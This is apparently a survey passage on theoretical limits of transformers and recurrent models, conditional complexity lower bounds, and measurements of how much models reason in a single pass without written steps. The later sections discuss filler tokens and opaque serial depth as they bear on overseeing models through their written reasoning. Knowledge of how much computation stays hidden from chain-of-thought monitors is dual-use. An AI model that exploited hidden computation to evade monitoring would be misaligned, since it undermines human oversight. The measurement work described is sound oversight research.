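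- **Recurrence only.** Over all choices of j, the n-bit strings lead to at least 2^(n−1) different lists of answers. The state must distinguish them before the model reads j, so it needs at least n − 1 bits. Writing more tokens afterwards cannot recover what the state has lost.

The first of these bounds is weak at realistic lengths. It raises N to the power 1/(d − 1), where d is the depth of the simulating circuit, so if d were 30, a million input symbols would force a scratchpad of length only 1.6, ignoring constants. The result also depends on constant precision. With logarithmic precision, the four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues computes parity in a decoder, and attention can do the rest of the task, so the task no longer separates the two architectures. Steifer avoids the conjecture by using a stricter model of arithmetic, and Merrill and colleagues allow more precision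 but assume that TC0 differs from NC1.

### Limits based on running time

Another family of limits concerns how fast a computer can evaluate a model. Attention on n tokens compares n² pairs of positions. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Josh Alman and Zhao Song, 2023) shows that, for vectors of length about log n, whether the result can be approximated faster depends on the size B of the largest entry in the queries and keys. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), a low-degree polynomial approximates the exponential function well enough to avoid computing all the scores, and the time falls to n^(1+o(1)). If B is of order √(log n), no algorithm can approximate attention in time n^(2−ε) for any ε > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

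*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, by Alman and Hantao Yu (2024), proves a conditional separation between transformers and subquadratic models. A transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents. Under SETH, or the weaker orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm can do this in time n^(2−ε) for any ε > 0. Mamba and other models that run that fast therefore can't do it, regardless of their design or training.

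SETH is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention at most k variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm does much better when k is large, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) time. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) time for some δ > 0.

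The orthogonal vectors problem provides the link to attention. Its input is n vectors of 0s and 1s, and the question is whether two of them have no 1 in the same position. The conjecture, as stated in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2017), is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) for vectors of length c log n.

To see why SETH implies this, suppose a formula has 40 variables and 100 conditions. There are 2²⁰ assignments to the first 20 variables and 2²⁰ to the other 20. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with 100 entries, 0 for each condition it satisfies and 1 for each it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. In general, n variables give N = 2^(n/2) vectors for each half, so an algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in time N^(2−ε) would solve the formula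 in time 2^((1−ε/2)n), which SETH rules out.

### Which limits survive the refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs by their models that ETH is false. Both algorithms take time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n),

according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the time is below 2^(δn) for every δ > 0 once n is large enough. OpenAI's algorithm handles every fixed k, which refutes SETH as well. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler refutation.

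None of this makes solving actual formulas faster. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would drop below n only for more than 65,536 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the better of its two algorithms is plain exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

The limits on attention could still hold if SETH is false. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, so refuting SETH removes a reason to believe the conjecture but does not refute it. The new algorithms also do not solve orthogonal vectors. They work on the short formula that describes all the vectors in the reduction above, and an arbitrary list of a million vectors has no such short description.

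*Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) points out that most results citing SETH used it only through orthogonal vectors. These results still hold if we assume instead that orthogonal vectors is hard, a change that Alman and Yu's theorem already allows for. Alman and Song's lower bound for attention reduces from the problem of approximately finding the closest pair between two sets of points. It also survives, because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that this problem has a truly subquadratic algorithm if and only if orthogonal vectors has one. Alman and Song's fast algorithm for small entries never needed an assumption. The previous section's argument that computing many ANDs with few neurons requires sparse inputs also uses orthogonal vectors and is unaffected.

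The orthogonal vectors conjecture itself seems to be open still, but much less supports it than before. In 2018 Amir Abboud and others argued that if it were false, certain sparse circuits would have satisfiability algorithms much faster than 2ⁿ, which then seemed implausible. The new algorithms achieve this anyway, since a short formula can describe a sparse circuit. Related conjectures have fallen as well:

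- **3SUM.** The conjecture was that finding three of n integers that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved the problem in time O(n^1.9992).
- **Hyperclique.** The hypothesis was that finding k mutually connected points in a hypergraph takes essentially exhaustive search. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes it, and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes algorithms that break both this hypothesis and its counterpart for ordinary graphs.

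*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* responds to these refutations with unconditional lower bounds for orthogonal vectors. These bounds apply only to constant-depth circuits. A circuit that simulates a general algorithm can be deep, so the bounds don't limit running time and can't replace the conjecture in the theorems about attention.

### Conjectures that are still open

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NC1, or even from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question about P as open in August 2026, and no result since then appears to answer either question. P versus NP was also open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

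The known inclusions are

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ PSPACE,

where L contains the problems solvable with logarithmic memory and PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory. A classical theorem proves that L is smaller than PSPACE. A transformer whose simulating circuits a simple rule can generate therefore provably cannot solve the hardest problems in PSPACE at every length. At least one of the inclusions is strict, but the theorem does not identify it as the one between TC0 and NC1, which the results on permutations need.

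The conjecture that clusters need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one cycle from two seems to be open, and a proof would be a breakthrough. A machine with memory N^ε can evaluate about ε · log N levels of a circuit with two-input gates in one round, because the inputs to those levels fit in its memory. With enough machines, every problem in NC1 therefore takes a constant number of rounds. Tim Roughgarden, Sergei Vassilvitskii and Joshua Wang used this observation in 2016 to explain why round lower bounds are hard to prove. The cycle problem is in L, since an algorithm can walk around a cycle while remembering only a few positions. If the problem needs on the order of log N rounds even with polynomially many machines, then NC1 is strictly smaller than L, and TC0 is strictly smaller than P.

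| Assumption | Limits that rest on it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Constant-depth transformers cannot compose permutations of five objects, and attention alone cannot do state-based recall | Open |
| TC0 ≠ P | Log-precision transformers cannot solve linear systems exactly at every length | Open |
| One cycle versus two cycles | Following k links takes on the order of log k layers | Open |
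| Orthogonal vectors | Attention with large entries takes quadratic time, and no subquadratic model finds the most similar documents | Seems open |
| SETH | Originally the same limits as for orthogonal vectors | False |
| ETH | None of the limits above | False |

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson explains that both proofs end with a diagonalisation, which builds a problem that differs from every small circuit in turn. Such proofs should avoid the natural-proofs barrier, the obstacle to lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more, but they have not yet produced a lower bound that separates TC0 from NC1.

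The bound is far from tight. The permanent of a matrix is the same sum as the determinant, but with only plus signs. For an n × n matrix, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, these are about 2²¹ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

### Two gaps that closed after decades

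The upper and lower bounds on the exponent of matrix multiplication met in November 2026. The standard method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ operations, and Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s that about n^2.81 are enough. Later constructions brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered it to 9/4, a result listed in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The only general lower bound was still 2, because an algorithm has to produce n² numbers. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot be lower than 9/4.

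For n = 1,000, again ignoring constants, these exponents correspond to a billion operations for the obvious method, about 260 million for Strassen's, 5.6 million for the optimal one and one million for the old lower bound. The optimal exponent is therefore above 2, although Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was 2. Half a century of improving constructions had made that a natural expectation. Constructions did reach the trivial limit for the depth of ReLU networks, where two hidden layers turned out to be enough for any maximum, but for matrix multiplication the lower bound also had to rise.

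The discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N numbers into its frequencies, has a similar history. The fast Fourier transform of the 1960s uses about N log N operations. In October an OpenAI model reduced the exponent of the logarithm to slightly less than 1. In November it proved that N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates are necessary and sufficient. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5.

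The October list also contains a method for multiplying n-digit integers in fewer than n log n steps. This could narrow the only gap in Amiri and colleagues' bounds on written steps. If the new method runs equally fast on a Turing machine, a transformer that writes one token per step could multiply N-bit numbers in fewer tokens than the N log N their construction uses.

### Element distinctness

The paper on matrix multiplication also contains a lower bound for ordinary circuits. Element distinctness asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. For a list of 2ʷ numbers of 2w bits each, the input has n = 2w · 2ʷ bits. Any circuit of two-input gates for this problem needs on the order of

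n(log n)^η

gates or more, for some constant η > 0. This is the first superlinear bound of its kind. Almost all functions need exponentially many gates, as a counting argument shows, but for explicit functions in NP the best earlier lower bound was only about 3.1n.

OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers networks of tensors (arrays of numbers that the network multiplies together), not circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies the missing step in Lean. A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a lower bound for networks carries over to circuits. The proof is by contradiction and gives no value for η. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes on the order of n log n gates, so the upper and lower bounds differ only in the power of the logarithm.

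The theorem implies that element distinctness needs more than a constant times n wires in circuits of symmetric gates, whatever their depth. A symmetric gate with k inputs can be built from on the order of k two-input gates, which count the ones and look up the answer, so a symmetric circuit with few wires would give an ordinary circuit with few gates. This supersedes the remark by Chen and colleagues that no natural function was known to need more than a constant times n wires in depth-three circuits of symmetric gates.

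This bound is still too weak to limit encoders. A lower bound for the kind of encoders Chen and colleagues considered would imply that some function needs n^(1+ε/2) wires for some ε > 0, far more than n times a power of log n. Attention also compares n² pairs, so a transformer already does much more work than the new bound requires. Element distinctness is in AC0, since a shallow circuit can compare all pairs of numbers at once, so the result cannot separate TC0 from NC1 either.

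### Separations at practical sizes and after training

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models on both of their tasks, and the architectures with the theoretical advantage performed better on each. On index lookup, one-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect on strings of up to 400 symbols. Recurrent models with up to six layers and width 256 got worse beyond 100 symbols, even with ten times as many training steps. On nested brackets, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but did poorly on longer strings, while LSTMs, Mamba and two-layer transformers, all of width 64, stayed nearly perfect up to 400.

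The theorems don't explain these failures, because the strings were much too short. At 32 bits per number, a hidden state of 256 numbers can store 8,192 bits, or about 1,365 symbols from the experiment's alphabet of 64. The bracket bound applies to one attention head of width 256 with 16-bit numbers only at about 23,000 symbols. The models failed at lengths where suitable weights may well exist, so the differences may come from how easily each architecture learns the task.

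The gap is larger still for modern recurrent layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores 552,960 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits at 16-bit precision, which is enough to hold about 500,000 tokens verbatim from a vocabulary of 100,000. The index lookup bound therefore does not prevent even one such layer from remembering a long book exactly, though training may not produce a layer that does.

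Merrill and colleagues made an unusually close comparison on natural text between Olmo Hybrid and the transformer Olmo 3 7B, which have nearly the same size and training data. Olmo Hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It also scored higher on a recall benchmark at 64,000 tokens, with 76.9 against 70.9, when both models used the same method to extend their context. At 4,000 tokens it scored lower, with 92.8 against 95.8.

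These gains are hard to trace to the proved separation. The recurrent layers replaced attention layers that covered only the latest 4,096 tokens, so better long-range recall is expected. The separation concerns tracking variables in code, but after pretraining the hybrid did worse on code, scoring 17.1 against 19.6 on a group of coding benchmarks and 2.9 against 6.3 on a harder one called LBPP. After further training on a more selective mix of data, the two models were nearly level on both, at 32.9 against 32.1 and 17.7 against 17.8. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why more power on formal problems should help with unrelated benchmarks, but they offer a theoretical argument that it can, by making training more efficient overall.

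## Trained models without written reasoning: measured performance and serial depth

The benchmark scores of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 describe two particular sets of weights, whereas a theorem about expressivity covers every set of weights an architecture allows. A measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves 45% of a set of problems with some prompt, a better prompt or further training may raise that score. An upper bound has to come from the architecture, because the number of layers limits the model whatever its prompt or weights.

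The two kinds of bound are easiest to compare when a model must answer without chain of thought. A language model produces each token in one forward pass through its layers. Results from the last layers can reach the first layers only through the tokens the model writes. People who oversee models by reading their written reasoning therefore want to know how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

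### Mathematics in a single pass

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured this in the December 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only a number. Where the interface allowed it, Greenblatt also began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the answer had to come next.

Such a score is evidence about computation only if the model has not memorised the answers. On several well-known problem sets, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without reasoning, and its accuracy did not fall on harder problems, which suggests memorisation. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, mainly American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. On these, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them in a single pass and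 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a student who had qualified for the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. When given the problem statement five times, the model solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes. Of these, it solved one about the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (105) and missed one about the number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8). The time estimates are rough because they come from a model, not from timed students.

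### Answers that require several facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post of January 2026, Greenblatt built questions that require up to four facts in sequence. Answering "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" takes two facts, that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A three-fact question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Every type of question has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one scores below 5%. Some prompts also contained filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer.

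| Model | Two facts | Two facts, filler | Three facts | Three facts, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two facts and 3.9% on three with its best-performing prompt, and no model did much better than chance on four. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch reasoning off in Google's interface. Greenblatt marked every reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

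Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. When the prompt included lookup tables with all the facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question that needed two or three lookups and more than three quarters of those that needed four. The number of steps alone therefore does not explain the failures on recalled facts.

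Training experiments on smaller models had suggested that linking facts is very hard. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not with another invented fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. All were at least 99% accurate when asked directly for a person's year of birth. When they first had to identify the person through another fact, only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most models were close to guessing. The paper notes that larger models with more data may do better.

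Forecasts based on early failures have also been unreliable. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and asked whether by 2026 any could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

### Filler tokens from 2023 to 2026

In theory, padding makes transformers more powerful, but the first experiments with filler in language models found no benefit. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and others replaced Claude's written reasoning with dots and saw no gain. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a follow-up post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Filler tokens carry no information about the task, but they do give the model extra positions in which to compute. A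 comment on the post overlooked this when it argued that filler should never help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler on algorithmic tasks if they are trained to do so.

Newer models benefit without special training. The table gives some of Greenblatt's results on the 907 competition problems.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times | Filler up to 300 |
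|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

Greenblatt estimates that once a model can benefit from having a problem repeated, the repeats let it solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long. A model's score without repeats is not enough to predict its gain. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both solved 20.9% of the problems when given each one once, but with repeats Sonnet 3.5 solved 26.1% and GPT-5.1 solved 20.3%.

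The filler tokens themselves improve the score, rather than any encouragement the model gets from being told it has extra space to process the problem. In a follow-up test, Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% when the prompt contained filler without announcing it, and 45.8% when the prompt announced filler but contained none.

Repeating a question can help because the words of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including words that the mask hid from them the first time. In the task that Chen and colleagues used to prove a limit on decoders, a second copy of the tables would come after the query, so the doubling construction would work again. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that, when models did not reason first, repeating the prompt raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none.

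Results with filler are much less uniform. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), the best type and amount of filler differed across small open models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. With Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler tested helped at counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped at arithmetic with five to seven operations. On four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without solved examples gave the best results with ten solved examples.

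The measured effect of filler on DeepSeek V3 depended on the task. Greenblatt found that filler raised its accuracy on generated arithmetic only from 16.7% to 18.0%, which could be chance. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested it on systems of equations such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", where the model has to find 81 before it can find 164. Filler raised its accuracy on these from 31% to 61%.

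Brauer and colleagues also found intermediate results, such as the 81, in the vectors at the filler positions. For pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but different intermediate results, they then replaced the attention keys and values at one question's filler positions with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model uses what it computes there. However, it switched to that answer in only 6% of cases.

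Filler tokens can improve a model's score without adding computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication when the filler tokens could not attend to anything before them, including the question. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by shifting positions or attention. The higher score is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do.

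### Defining opaque serial depth

Filler adds positions but no layers, and the number of layers limits how many computations can run in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the tokens it reads and writes.

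Serial depth is the length of the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. Each gate in the circuit adds or multiplies two numbers, takes the larger or smaller of them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the number of model parameters. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table would make almost any computation shallow.

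Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Most of the depth comes from sums. Multiplying a vector of 1,152 numbers by a row of weights takes one step for the products, which can all be computed at once, and 11 more to add them in pairs, since 2¹¹ is the first power of two above 1,152.

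### One layer of Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the Google models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, each position attends only to a window of 512 tokens. The longest path through one of these layers has the following steps.

| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Normalise the vector | 17 |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 12 |
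| Normalise queries and keys | 14 |
| Add position information and rescale | 3 |
| Compute the scores | 9 |
| Softmax over 512 positions | 11 |
| Weighted sum of the values | 10 |
| Multiply by the output matrix | 12 |
| Normalise and add to the old vector | 18 |
| Normalise again | 17 |
| Feedforward network | 28 |
| Normalise and add to the old vector | 18 |
| Total | 169 |

The other four layers attend to the whole input, which can be up to 32,768 tokens long. Two of the sums then have 32,768 terms instead of 512, and each takes 15 steps instead of 9, so these layers have depth 181. Reading the input token and computing the output add 48. The bound for the whole model is

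22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Doubling the input length adds only 8 to this figure, about 0.2%. Filler can therefore nearly double a model's accuracy on three-fact questions while barely changing a bound of this kind.

### Bounds for larger and different models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. It misses some shortcuts and gives bounds about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand.

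| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Mixture of experts, 11 billion active parameters | 28 | Not calculated | 4,096 |

A mixture-of-experts model has many feedforward networks side by side in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Extra experts add parameters but little serial depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such models probably have lower depth than dense ones. However, the models they compared also differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers against 48 for Gemma 3 12B, and they evaluated it at 512 tokens instead of 128,000. The difference in length probably matters less than the difference in layers, because depth grows only logarithmically with length.

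A mixture-of-experts model can still have a high bound on serial depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used a program of the same kind on Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name indicates four billion active parameters, and got 21,235 at 256,000 tokens, higher than any of the Gemma 3 figures. The paper also gives bounds for DiffusionGemma, which vary greatly with what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma writes a block of text by revising it in up to 48 steps, and passes a set of vectors from each step to the next along with the tokens. The bound is 23,571 if those vectors count as interpretable and 608,016 if they do not, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

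Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tightened the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Since Gemma's activations have 16 bits, two fit into each number, and the first gate of a sum can add four products at once. They also compute most normalisation factors alongside the main path instead of before it. A layer with a 512-token window then has depth 73 instead of 169. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S tokens of input, their estimate is

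L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

For Gemma 3 1B, the approximate serial depth is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. No openly available model that reasons in text was found to have a serial depth above 17,000.

### Why the ceiling is so far above the measurements

A depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. In the layer above, 124 of the 169 steps are additions within long sums or comparable operations on many numbers. A table lookup, which a person would count as one step, needs a whole attention layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 attention layers, so the construction that follows one link per layer could follow about 26 links, and doubling could follow many more. The best measured models can chain two or three facts, so the bound on serial depth clearly does not explain why they fail at four.

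A trained model also stores its facts in particular layers. If it finds the first answer in a two-step question only in a late layer, the layers that hold the second fact may have already run. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eden Biran and others that supports this explanation. Copying vectors from late layers back into early ones, so that the model could use them again, corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers to such questions.

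Even a tight bound on depth would exclude only tasks that need a longer chain of operations than the model can perform in a single pass. Complexity theorists can rarely prove that a particular task needs one. For example, if no circuit of reasonable size can skip any rounds of a scrambling function, Gemma 3 1B cannot apply that function to a number 10,000 times in a single pass, but nobody has proved that condition for any function that people would use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning under uncertainty, which shallow circuits cannot solve if widely believed conjectures hold. That result describes how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so it does not establish which planning problems are too large for 4,490 steps.

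Some of the serial depth cannot contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps each time, or 12,200 in total, though the rescaling involves no learned weights and very little arithmetic. They call this a flaw in their definition. Without these operations, the model's longest path is 25% shorter.

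### Narrowing the gap

Better prompts can raise the measured scores, as filler and repeats have done. Fine-tuning a model to answer without written steps can also raise them, but it may give the model abilities it did not have before. In that case, the new score is a lower bound for the architecture, not for the original model. Sheffield and colleagues say this makes single-pass scores hard to interpret, as does the opposite risk that a model with too little prompting or training performs below its ability.

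Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Yuntian Deng and others that gradually removed written reasoning steps during fine-tuning, after which a model solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems with no visible reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, but neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

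Cleverer circuits can lower the upper bound on serial depth, as they did when it fell from 4,490 to 1,954, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to paths that do little computation. Neither approach would show what a model can compute with a given depth. That would require proofs that specific tasks need a certain depth at specific sizes, or an argument that uses the actual weights, for example which layers hold which facts.

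So far, measured performance has risen more than serial depth. On Greenblatt's competition problems, GPT-4 solved 17% and GPT-5.2 solved 31% with repeats. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that over a longer period, the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, has stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years, unless developers switch to architectures that pass hidden vectors from one token to the next.
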